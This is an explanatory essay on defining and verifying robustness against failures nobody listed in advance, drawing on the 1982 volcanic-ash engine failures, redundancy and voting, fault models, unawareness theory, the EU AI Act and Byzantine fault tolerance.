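# Defining and verifying robustness against failures that cannot be listed in advance

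## What does it mean to guard against a failure nobody has listed?

In engineering and computer science, a system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when something goes wrong, such as a broken part, a corrupted input or an attack. Engineers can often prove or measure robustness against disturbances they have named beforehand. Robustness against unnamed disturbances is harder to establish, because engineers have to specify what a proof or measurement covers. One common response is to give a system several parts that do the same job but are built differently, in the hope that whatever stops one will leave another running. Aviation and nuclear engineers have argued about this problem for decades, and engineers who build systems out of AI models now face it too.

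### The Jakarta incident

On the night of 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flying from Kuala Lumpur to Perth at 37,000 feet entered a cloud of volcanic ash just south of Jakarta. Mount Galunggung had begun erupting again about two hours earlier, and neither the crew nor the airline knew. According to the accident summary *B742, en-route, south southeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 1982*, the engines may have run normally for as little as two or three minutes before all four failed in quick succession. The World Meteorological Organization's *Volcanic Ash Clouds and Gases* puts the time without power at sixteen minutes, during which the aircraft sank to 12,000 feet. By then it was in clear air, and the crew were able to restart the engines and land at Jakarta with nobody hurt.

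A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, so three of the four are in a sense spare. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, reports that engineers thought losing all four on one flight was as good as impossible, and that pilots learned to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. He writes that "Nobody had considered the possibility of volcanic ash," which is somewhat overstated. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Manual on Volcanic Ash, Radioactive Material and Toxic Chemical Clouds* records that aircraft had met ash before, though generally with no worse results than sandblasted cockpit windows and blocked pitot tubes (the forward-facing tubes that sense airspeed). The British Airways crew that lost all four engines to ash also seem to have practised losing all engines in a simulator, since they were surprised that the electrical supply held up better than it had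 in training. So people knew about ash and had rehearsed losing four engines, but apparently no one had connected the two.

All four engines stopped because they took in the same ash-filled air and had the same nozzle guide vanes, the fixed blades that direct hot gas onto the turbine. Ash melted in the hot part of each engine and stuck to the vanes until too little gas could get through. Once the engines had stopped, the deposits cooled and turned brittle, and the repeated restart attempts shook some of them loose.

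### Faults, failures and spare parts

The standard vocabulary for such events comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. A fault is the cause, or what investigators judge to be the cause. One part's failure can be a fault in the larger system. For an engine, the ash was the fault and the loss of power was the failure. For the aircraft, the dead engine was a fault that three working engines should have compensated for.

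A specification sets out what a system must do and under which conditions. Avižienis and colleagues say it should give the acceptable frequency and severity of failures "for specified classes of faults and a given use environment". Those classes make up the fault model, the set of faults, inputs or attacks that a guarantee covers. Robustness in the strict sense is acceptable behaviour under every disturbance in a stated fault model; in the loose sense it is acceptable behaviour under disturbances in general. An unlisted failure is one that the designers did not name in the specification, and often could not have named. It still counts as a failure for Avižienis and colleagues, who judge failure by the system's purpose rather than the wording of its specification. They add that people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened. For example, an engine built to withstand swallowing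 a four-pound bird has failed if it stops in ash, even if its specification does not mention ash.

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job. The arithmetic is easy so long as failures are independent, which means that the failure of one component leaves the chance of another's failing unchanged. Suppose each engine has a probability p = 0.0001 of failing on a given flight, a figure Downer uses for illustration. Two independent engines then both fail with probability p², or one in a hundred million. For four engines it is p⁴, or 10⁻¹⁶. Now add a single cause that stops all four at once, with probability c per flight, and keep the engines independent otherwise. The chance of losing everything becomes

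c + (1 − c)p⁴

If c is one in ten million (an invented number), the total is about 10⁻⁷, a billion times the earlier answer. Improving the engines or adding a fifth of the same kind hardly changes the total, because both affect only the p⁴ term. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several redundant components fail together.

Identical copies are a reasonable defence against parts that wear out at random, but they do little against a design mistake, since every copy contains it. For this reason engineers use design diversity, a form of redundancy in which they deliberately build the components differently. Encounters with volcanic ash provide a rough test of this approach. The British Airways aircraft had Rolls-Royce engines. On 13 July 1982 a Singapore Airlines 747 flew into ash from the same volcano and lost power on two engines according to WMO, or on three according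 to the *B742* summary, which adds that these were Pratt & Whitney engines. In December 1989 a 747 approaching Anchorage lost all four of its General Electric engines to ash from Redoubt Volcano. *Volcanic Ash and Aviation Safety*, the symposium proceedings edited by Casadevall (1994), covers this event at length. Engines from all three manufacturers had the same weakness, presumably because they all ran hot enough to melt the ash.

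Architectural diversity is design diversity in a system's basic structure, such as the type of model or how the parts fit together, and not just in who made it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend something of this sort when they propose to "guard" an AI component with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered.

The thrust of four engines adds up without any extra mechanism, but redundant components that produce information need a voter, which combines their outputs into one. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann described the basic scheme, which feeds the same data to several identical machines and accepts the result that most of them give. Two machines are too few for this. As the 747 descended through 20,000 feet, its two primary airspeed indications differed by 50 knots, so the crew knew that at least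 one was wrong but had to work out which. With three readings, a voter can accept the two that agree, but this fails if ash blocks two of the airspeed tubes in the same way. The voter can also fail, so designers sometimes replicate it.

The probability of failure on demand measures how likely a system is to fail on one input drawn from those it meets in use. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a million demands as an example of the kind of bound that people want. This probability can depend on where the system is used as well as how it is built. A 747 that flies only over the North Sea and an identical one that flies over Java face different demands, so they may have different probabilities of failure.

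### Why the list stays incomplete

Sometimes the kind of failure is familiar, but there are too many instances to list. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers can receive about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different pairs, and checking them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. The same problem arises with combinations of failures in airliners. A million parts form about 500 billion pairs, and Downer points out that a dead engine together with failed rudder hydraulics is a different emergency from either alone. When the kind of failure is known, though, a rule such as "any pair of 64-bit numbers" can describe the cases without listing them, and testers can draw samples from whatever the rule describes. The number of cases is the first limit on testing. It also makes it hard to know whether separately written programs, or different AI models, fail on the same inputs, since no one can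 compare them on every input.

Volcanic ash in a jet engine was different because the designers had not thought of that kind of failure. Whether a list would have included it depends on how specific the entries are. Avižienis and colleagues sort faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault arises inside or outside the system and whether nature or a person causes it. That gives 256 combinations, of which they find 31 likely, and they allow that more may turn up. Ash fits one of their classes, as a natural, external, physical fault, so someone could have listed it in that broad sense without knowing about the Galunggung eruption. But an engineer cannot test a turbine against so broad a class. A useful listing has to be detailed enough for someone to design for the failure.

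Designers can also foresee that a part will fail but be wrong about how. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth pitched upwards without any command from the crew after an accelerometer failed. The accelerometer had a backup, but, as Downer recounts, the designers had assumed that a failed unit would put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer could not interpret correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that failures in complex systems often come from unanticipated interactions among components that are each working correctly, and they count Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France 447 among their examples. Even a complete list of the ways each part can break would miss failures of this kind.

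Several of the harder problems in this subject arise from kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. A formal requirement that a system survive "every failure" must specify which failures it covers, and here there is no agreed set. This is why guarantees that hold whatever the cause are attractive. Not knowing the faults is also the reason to build parts differently from one another, since an engineer who knew of a fault would usually just remove it. And when several lines of evidence support a claim of safety, they may share an assumption that nobody has noticed.

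Finally, some failures cannot be listed because they do not exist yet. An attacker will choose them later, or a change in the surroundings will cause them. Avižienis and colleagues expect "new forms of maliciousness" as a matter of course. Unlike bad luck, an attacker can study the fault model and look for whatever lies outside it. Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) report in *Beyond Robustness*, a survey of multi-robot systems, that the best-designed complex networks withstand random component failures but remain very fragile to targeted attacks. A change in the surroundings can also make past tests a poor guide to future use, so any inference from one to the other depends on no such change having happened. Alexis (2020), in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, expects that robots will be less able to predict the environment ahead of them as people use them in more places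 and harder ones. An attacker is a particular concern for a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents work on, check or vote on a task, because one well-chosen message might mislead all of them.

A failure can move between these groups. After 1982 the aviation authorities put ash on the list: they wrote interim guidelines, adopted formal amendments to the international rules in March 1987, and built up a worldwide volcano watch. The Anchorage 747's engines failed two years and nine months after those amendments. By then everyone concerned knew about this kind of failure, but they did not know where a particular cloud was on a particular day, and Casadevall noted that aircraft radar could not detect ash. Morton (2017), in *Ash vs. airplanes*, counts 129 reported encounters between 1953 and 2009. Nine involved some engine shutdown in flight, and every aircraft landed safely.

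### Keeping going and coming back

A robust system keeps working through a disturbance, while a resilient one recovers or adapts after the disturbance has disrupted it. The British Airways 747 was resilient to ash but not robust against it. It recovered because the crew kept trying to restart the engines, and partly through luck, since according to WMO the aircraft "happened to fly out" of the ash as it descended. When the crew climbed to 15,000 feet to clear the mountains, they met the ash again and had to shut one engine down for good.

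Writers use "robustness" and "resilience" in conflicting ways. Prorok and colleagues use "robustness" for a system's ability to withstand bounded disturbances without changing its structure, and "resilience" for its ability to handle unknown, unmodelled ones by reorganising itself. On that usage, "robustness to unknown failures" is close to a contradiction in terms. The usage also assumes that unknown disturbances require reorganisation, but a ship with plenty of spare buoyancy may survive an unforeseen collision without reorganising anything. Alexis treats robustness as one ingredient of resilience, with redundancy as another, while Avižienis and colleagues list resilience as a synonym for fault tolerance, the avoidance of failure when faults are present. The plainer distinction between continuing to work during a disturbance and recovering after it suits this subject better, because it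 applies whether or not anyone foresaw the disturbance.

Resilience can belong to something larger than the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a railway resilient when its operators revise the signalling after a crash. The volcano watch is resilient in the same way. They warn that this kind of resilience does not apply directly to systems "too important to fail", where the harm would be irreversible and there would be no chance to adapt afterwards.

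### Chance and ignorance

People who assess risk distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, such as which face of a fair die will come up. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as whether the die is fair. Rolling the die many times reduces only the epistemic kind. An airline with good records could have known how often its engines failed but not which flight would be next, which is aleatory uncertainty. The uncertainty about ash was epistemic, because ash could already stop all four engines on 23 June 1982, but people did not yet know this. Some ignorance can remain even after a hazard is listed. According to the *B742* summary, investigators have still not been able to establish even a rough range for the density of the ash in the two 1982 encounters.

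The figure of 10⁻¹⁶ for losing all four engines makes no allowance for the possibility that their failures are not independent. An engineer might put the odds at one in a million that she has overlooked some common cause, and estimate that such a cause, if it exists, would stop all four engines on one flight in ten thousand. That possibility alone adds 10⁻¹⁰ to her probability of losing all four, which is a million times the original figure. She could not use records of single engines failing to check whether one in a million was the right estimate.

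Defenders of redundancy make two arguments. The performance argument is that a system fails less often with redundant components than without them. The epistemic argument is that redundancy gives engineers and regulators better grounds for claims about how often the system fails. Downer separates this epistemic argument from the use of redundancy as a way to build things.

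## Why is robustness to unknown failures hard to state as a formal requirement?

Anyone who argues that redundancy makes a system robust, or that it gives grounds for believing so, needs a statement of robustness to argue about. The usual one is a bound that holds for every disturbance in a set. Let D be the set of disturbances, which is the fault model in symbols, and let L(s, d) be the loss when system s meets disturbance d. Loss can be any measure of how badly things go. The requirement is then

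L(s, d) ≤ b for every d in D

where b is the most loss that the designers will accept. "For every" is stricter than "on average", since a good average can conceal a disaster on one rare disturbance. The order of choices matters too. The engineer fixes s first, and s then has to cope with whichever d turns up.

### Three airspeed sensors

Suppose three sensors measure an aircraft's airspeed, which is always between 100 and 500 knots. A working sensor gives the exact speed. A voter combines the three readings into one output, which must be within 10 knots of the true speed.

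Let D be "one sensor sticks at zero". Many voters meet the requirement, including those that take the median reading, take the largest reading, or average the nonzero readings. All three give exactly the right speed. A plain average fails because it gives 200 knots when the true speed is 300.

Now let D be "one sensor may give any reading". If that sensor reads 900 while the true speed is 300, the voter that takes the largest reading gives 900, and the one that throws out zeros and averages the rest gives 500. The median still gives 300, because two of the three readings equal the true speed, so the middle one must too.

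Finally, let D be "anything may happen", so that all three sensors may be wrong. Suppose they all read 200. The true speed might be 200, or it might be 400 with ash halving every reading. The voter receives the same three numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. No answer is within 10 knots of both 200 and 400, so no voter works. More sensors would not help, since this D allows them to be wrong too. An engineer who knew about the ash could double the readings, but she has to choose the voter before she knows about it.

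A useful requirement therefore needs a D between "one sensor sticks at zero" and "anything may happen". "One sensor may give any reading" is a good candidate, and computer scientists have proved guarantees of this sort, which hold whatever a faulty part does. But the engineer still has to justify the limit of one sensor by considering what could disable two together, and she may not have thought of everything that could.

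### How different fields choose the set

Researchers in adversarial robustness study small changes to an input that cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Their D is usually a ball, the set of all inputs within some distance of the original. For an image classifier, it might contain every picture in which no pixel has changed by more than 1%. For the sensors, it might allow each reading to shift by up to 10 knots, in which case the average, the median and the largest reading all pass. A sensor that sticks at zero shifts its reading by at least 100 knots, so this failure lies outside the ball.

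Another option is to limit the total disturbance. Dietterich (2017), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes how robust optimisation gives each uncertain number a region in which it may lie and looks for the solution that does best in the worst case. Such solutions can be too cautious, so researchers give the imagined adversary a budget, which limits the total disturbance. Suppose the adversary can shift the three airspeed readings by 30 knots in total. The average then moves by at most 10 knots and passes, but the median fails because the adversary can move it by 15 knots by shifting two sensors by 15 each. The table gives the worst error for three voters under each choice of D.

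| D | Average | Median | Largest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor sticks at zero | 167 knots | 0 | 0 |
| Two sensors stick at zero | 333 knots | 500 knots | 0 |
| One sensor gives any reading | no limit | 0 | no limit |
| Each reading shifts by up to 10 knots | 10 knots | 10 knots | 10 knots |
| Readings shift by 30 knots in total | 10 knots | 15 knots | 30 knots |
| Anything may happen | no limit | no limit | no limit |

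No voter is best in every row, so the engineer must choose D before she can choose a voter. She may even choose D without noticing. Dietterich cites a 2009 result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor about support vector machines, a common kind of classifier. Programmers often add a penalty to keep such a classifier simple. They showed that adding the penalty is equivalent to training against an adversary who can move the data points by a fixed total amount, set by the size of the penalty.

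In distributionally robust optimisation, D is a ball of probability distributions around one estimated from data, and the expected loss must stay below b for every distribution in it. Suppose maintenance records suggest that each airspeed sensor sticks at zero on 1% of flights, independently of the others. The median fails when two or three sensors stick, which has a probability of about 0.0003. Now let D contain every distribution that differs from this estimate by at most one percentage point on any event. The median's chance of failure is then at most 0.0103. This bound covers ash if ash and everything else missing from the records add no more than one percentage point to the chance of failure. The engineer doesn't have to list the failures, but she needs a reason to believe that one percentage point is enough.

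Other ways of measuring closeness exclude new kinds of failure altogether. Dietterich describes a method that maximises the average result over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%, instead of over all cases. Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone showed in 2015 that this is equivalent to guarding against an adversary who multiplies the model's probabilities by limited factors. Such an adversary can make a listed failure more common but cannot introduce one to which the model assigns zero probability, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

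In AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, the disturbance may be a mistake in the goal. Researchers can model this mistake as an adversary that misleads the system about how good its options are. The adversary can make one terrible option look excellent or many options look slightly too good, but the total deception is limited. A quantiliser is a decision rule that does well against such an adversary. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might plausibly take, ranks the actions by how good they appear, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

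Suppose an adversary distributes hidden harm across 1,000 equally likely actions, averaging at most 0.01 per action and totalling at most 10. A system that always takes the best-looking action could cause all 10, because the adversary could put all the harm on that action. A quantiliser with q = 10% picks each of the top 100 actions with probability 1/100, so its expected harm is at most 10/100, or 0.1. In general, the bound is the average harm divided by q, however the adversary distributes the harm. The bound gets much weaker over a series of decisions, because each decision can make a bad choice up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 10%, a hundred decisions could make a disastrous sequence up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

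### Putting probabilities on failures

A Bayesian might try to avoid choosing D by giving every failure a probability and picking the design with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an engineer has only ever seen sensors stick at zero, so she gives that fault a probability of 1% per sensor and other faults no probability. Her best voter takes the largest reading, since that is right even when two sensors are stuck. But a single sensor that reads too high makes this voter wrong. The accelerometer on the Boeing 777 from Perth failed in much this way, with a high voltage where its designers had assumed zero.

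More evidence would not correct her. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If one sensor reads 900 and the others read 300, these readings have probability zero under every hypothesis in her model, and to update her beliefs she would have to divide zero by zero.

She could instead assign some probability to every possible set of three readings. But then she has to decide how likely two faulty sensors are to agree. If she assumes that faulty sensors err independently, she will conclude that two matching readings are almost certainly right, and ash that blocks two tubes in the same way will mislead her. Her model includes this failure, but she has given it far too low a probability.

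In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) side with John Kay and Mervyn King, who wrote, "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." They contrast this with the economist Milton Friedman's view that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to "every conceivable event". Friedman may be right about events that people have conceived of, but his view leaves out failures that nobody has thought of.

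A similar objection to the bounded adversary is that choosing a class of adversaries is hardly easier than choosing a class of goals to be uncertain about. This seems right for unlisted failures, since both methods miss whatever the designer leaves out. But specifying a set requires less information than specifying a prior. An engineer who assumes that at most one sensor is faulty need not say how often sensors fail or what a faulty one reads. If her assumption is true, the median reading works in every case.

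### Modelling unawareness

If the trouble is that engineers are unaware of some failures, perhaps a model could represent their unawareness directly. Economists have tried this because people cannot write contracts for events they do not foresee. One of their examples is the economist Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wanted, and without knowing that he had missed anything.

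Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the usual kind of model cannot represent this except in trivial cases. Such a model has a set Ω of states, each of them a complete description of how the world might be. An event E is a set of states, such as all those in which ash blocks a sensor. K(E) is the set of states in which the engineer knows that E has happened, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of the possibility of E. The symbol ¬ means "not", so ¬K(E) contains all the states in which she does not know E. Dekel and colleagues impose three conditions:

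- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). If she is unaware of ash, she does not know that there is ash, and she does not know that she does not know.
- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. She can never know that ash is the thing she is unaware of, although she may know that she is unaware of something.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of ash, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

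Now add necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that she always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "either there is ash or there is not". The proof is then one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose an agent is unaware of an event E, and let U(E) be the event that she is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of U(E). By plausibility, she then does not know that she does not know U(E). But by KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole state space Ω, which means she does not know Ω. This is impossible, because by necessitation she knows Ω in every state. She is therefore never unaware of any event.

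Dekel and colleagues get similar results without necessitation, so that assumption alone is not to blame. They can replace it with monotonicity, which says that if E implies F, anyone who knows E knows F. A person who is unaware of one event then knows nothing. They can also replace it with weak necessitation, which only requires that someone aware of an event know obvious truths about it, such as "if there is ash, there is ash". A person who is unaware of one event is then unaware of every event and knows nothing.

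Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions in the standard model: that every state makes each proposition either true or false, and that whether someone knows a proposition depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They suggest dropping the first because the standard model uses the same states to describe how the analyst and the person in the model think the world might be, and an unaware person's descriptions should be less complete.

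### Replies to the theorem

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, develop this suggestion by using many state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others. If the propositions are "a sensor is stuck" and "there is ash", the richest space has four states, one for each combination of truth values. A poorer space has only two, "stuck" and "not stuck". If all the states an engineer considers possible lie in the poorer space, "there is ash" is neither true nor false in any of them, and she is unaware of it. This model satisfies the three conditions of Dekel and colleagues along with weak necessitation.

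The model also allows different people to be unaware of different things. Heifetz and colleagues give the example of a firm's owner who knows there may be a lawsuit but is unaware of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Two safety reviewers could differ in the same way. However, someone with the full vocabulary has to write down the richest space. An engineer can therefore use the model to describe another person's unawareness, but not to find what is missing from her own list.

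Others defend the standard model. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that a person with genuine unawareness violates necessitation anyway, and proposes a revised version that avoids the impossibility. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that Dekel and colleagues impose their conditions in every state of the model, when the conditions should hold only in states that represent situations the analyst wants to describe. Other states may only represent what a person considers possible. With the conditions limited this way, they construct a standard model with three states in which someone is unaware of one event without being unaware of everything.

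They also prove their own impossibility result, which assumes that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. They doubt the second assumption for some kinds of awareness, and they distinguish attending to something from having the concepts needed to think about it. The gap before the Jakarta incident was probably one of attention, since people already had the concepts of ash and of losing four engines. An engineer might be able to fill such a gap by going through combinations of things she already knows about, but that would not help with a failure she has no concept of.

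Karni and Vierø (2014) give the reply closest to engineering practice. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, they add an outcome that means "none of the above". In their example, each of two medicines may succeed, fail or have an unforeseen side effect. Only four of the nine possible states can be fully described. A decision-maker can give the other five a probability, and can give the unknown outcome a utility that expresses how much she fears it or looks forward to it.

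If each of the three airspeed sensors can work, stick at zero or do "something else", there are 27 states, and 19 of them involve at least one "something else". A cautious engineer can count all 19 as failures and bound the chance of failure by the chance of a listed failure plus the chance of "something else". This bound is sound, but she still needs a source for the second number. She also cannot use those 19 states to compare voters, because "something else" does not specify what the sensor will read. To check L(s, d) ≤ b, she has to know enough about d to work out the loss.

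Karni and Vierø also consider how a person should revise her beliefs when she learns of a new possibility. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010), she takes probability for it from the old possibilities in proportion to what they had. Suppose an engineer gave 98% to "all sensors work" and 2% to "a sensor is stuck", then learns that ash is also a possibility and gives it 1%. The old figures become 97.02% and 1.98%, so their ratio is still 49 to 1. The rule does not determine how much probability she should give to ash. In their later work, a discovery can also raise or lower her sense of how much is still unknown.

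### Wrong numbers and missing parts

Dietterich distinguishes model errors from unmodelled phenomena. If sensors stick on 2% of flights but the rate in the model is 1%, that is a model error. If the model omits ash, ash is an unmodelled phenomenon. He argues that every model will leave something out, because nobody can list all the conditions an action depends on or all the consequences it may have. He also argues that designers should leave some things out on purpose. As a rule of thumb, he takes a learned model's error rate to be proportional to its complexity divided by the amount of data, so a designer with little data needs a simple model.

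The mathematical results that Dietterich cites, with their regions and budgets, all concern model errors. For unmodelled phenomena he offers techniques such as detecting surprises, extending the model, learning causes instead of correlations, and using several models together. One of his projects identifies stream insects from photographs. The classifier had learned 29 classes, but a stream may contain others, so an anomaly detector first rejects any picture that looks too unfamiliar. An airspeed voter could likewise raise an alarm whenever two readings differ by more than 20 knots. That would catch many unforeseen faults in a single sensor, but not ash that lowered all three readings equally. Extending the model is also risky, since each new part may introduce an error.

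Lehman and colleagues make a broader criticism of machine learning, and especially of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They are concerned with Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as a probability. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a system will operate in the same world it learned in. Researchers have relaxed this assumption, but Lehman and colleagues argue that the experimenter still has to anticipate what might change. In robust reinforcement learning, she chooses D by specifying how far the rewards or the workings of the environment may vary. In meta-learning, where a system trains on many tasks so that it can adapt to new ones, she chooses D by specifying the distribution of tasks.

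The loss can also leave things out. The standard formula weights a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts about 0.004% as much as an immediate one. Training also usually treats each attempt at a task as separate, so a robot may learn to save a little time by wearing out its motors. And it tests one copy of a system, but a company may later run hundreds of copies that all fail in the same rare weather.

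Lehman and colleagues add that optimising a system against expected disturbances can make it more fragile to others, because the system comes to rely on whatever the designers assumed. Engineers call such systems "robust yet fragile". For example, the voter that takes the largest reading tolerates two sensors stuck at zero, where the median tolerates only one, but it fails if one sensor reads too high. Lehman and colleagues also cite the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, which they attribute partly to the false assumption that large numbers of risky loans would not default together. Their evidence comes from cases like this rather than experiments, so it does not establish how common the effect is.

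Some precautions help against many disturbances at once. Lehman and colleagues mention an aircraft that carries more fuel than it needs to reach its destination, which gives the crew more options in all sorts of emergencies. An engineer can see the value of this without listing the emergencies, but to prove that the fuel is enough, she has to say how long a delay or diversion it must cover.

"Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning" defines robustness to Knightian uncertainty as the capacity to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations that nobody could foresee. That is a reasonable aim, but a formal requirement has to hold for every situation in a specified set, and this definition doesn't specify one. The paper acknowledges that formalising unknown unknowns is "near-paradoxical", and it takes inspiration from biological evolution, which produces many different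 kinds of organism without a formal model.

### The EU's robustness rule

The European Union's AI Act legally requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be robust, but does not fix D. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which gives the wording from before a 2026 amendment to the Act, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur in the system or its environment. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article is more specific about attacks. It lists corrupted training data and adversarial examples, among others, but gives no figure for how much of the data an attacker might corrupt or how far an input might change. An inspector could not tell from this wording whether an airspeed voter has to survive one faulty sensor or two.

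Leaving D open lets a regulator hold a developer responsible for a failure that nobody had listed, and it gives developers less reason to prepare only for listed failures. The disadvantage is that developers cannot be sure beforehand that they have done enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they found had received little attention.

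Technical standards may supply some of the missing detail. Under the Act, a system is presumed to meet a legal requirement if it conforms to the matching harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, directs developers to prEN 18229-2, a draft standard on accuracy and robustness. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

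Partly because of this delay, legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems covered by the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. If the robustness standard specifies which disturbances to test, the committee that writes it will choose D for much of European industry. A system that passes those tests would then benefit from the legal presumption, even if it would fail under a disturbance the committee did not think of.

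## Which guarantees hold whatever the cause of the failure?

Engineers who cannot list every cause of failure can instead assume a limit on how many parts fail at once, how long the damage lasts or what an attacker can do. For example, the assumption that one sensor may give any reading covers a loose wire, a software bug and a saboteur. Several other guarantees also leave the cause open, but all of them depend on assumptions that engineers have to justify separately.

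### Parts that may do anything

A component has a Byzantine fault if it may do anything, including sending conflicting information to different parts of the system. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants. Some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

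In a computer system, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants the processors that use its reading. Connecting every processor to the same wire does not solve the problem, because a faulty sensor can put out a borderline voltage that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

Three generals cannot cope with one traitor among them. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant A to attack, but Lieutenant B tells A that the commander said "retreat". Either B is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and A cannot tell which. If B is lying, the commander is loyal and A must attack, so A has to attack whenever the commander tells him to. By the same reasoning, B has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending "attack" to A and "retreat" to B. Lamport and colleagues warn readers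 to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They had published a rigorous proof of this result two years earlier.

It follows that six generals cannot cope with two traitors. If they could, three generals could use the same method by each playing the parts of two. One traitor would then control only two of the six parts, so the three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument shows that 3f generals cannot cope with f traitors, so the minimum is 3f + 1.

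Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each then follows the majority of his three reports. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the other two each have two true reports and at most one false one, so they both follow the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision.

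With one traitor, this takes nine messages. Two traitors require seven generals, a third round and 156 messages. Three traitors require ten generals and 3,609 messages, although the generals could combine some of the messages. Lamport and colleagues conclude that the only way to reduce these requirements is to make assumptions about how parts fail.

One such assumption, that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, lets three generals cope with one traitor. If a treacherous commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants can show each other the two orders, see that he is a traitor and fall back on a default they agreed beforehand.

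The generals also have to notice when a message is missing, which requires a known limit on delays and clocks that roughly agree. The Internet has no such limit. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why a service then needs at least 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f faulty ones, even with signatures. With n copies, a user can wait for only n − f answers, because the faulty copies may never reply. But the f silent copies may just be slow, in which case f of the answers received may be false. The true answers must outnumber the false ones, so n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f. Castro and Liskov built a file system on this principle, and it ran only 3% slower than the standard version with a single copy.

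A trusted voter reduces the number of copies needed. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), shows that 2f + 1 copies are enough to tolerate f faulty ones when a voter takes the majority of their outputs, since at least f + 1 will still be right. If faulty copies stop without ever giving a wrong answer, f + 1 are enough. The copies still have to receive the same inputs in the same order, so the generals' problem can recur when the copies must agree on their inputs. The system can also fail if the voter does. Schneider describes an aircraft flap that needs no separate voter because 2f + 1 actuators push on it directly and it moves whichever way most of them push.

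Agreement does not guarantee that the answer is correct. If ash blocks every airspeed tube, the processors may all agree on the wrong speed. Besides agreement, Lamport and colleagues wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. Agreement does not keep data secret either. Castro and Liskov point out that one faulty copy can leak the data it holds, so extra copies give an attacker more places to steal from.

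### How often the assumptions hold

Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, defines assumption coverage as the probability that a system's assumptions hold in use, an idea he introduced in 1992. If X stands for the assumptions, the chance that the system works is

P(works) = P(works | X) × P(X) + P(works | not X) × P(not X)

A proof can show that P(works | X) is 1, but not what happens when X is false. The system might still work then, by luck. If X holds on 99.9% of flights, the proof alone cannot justify claiming that the system works on more than 99.9% of them.

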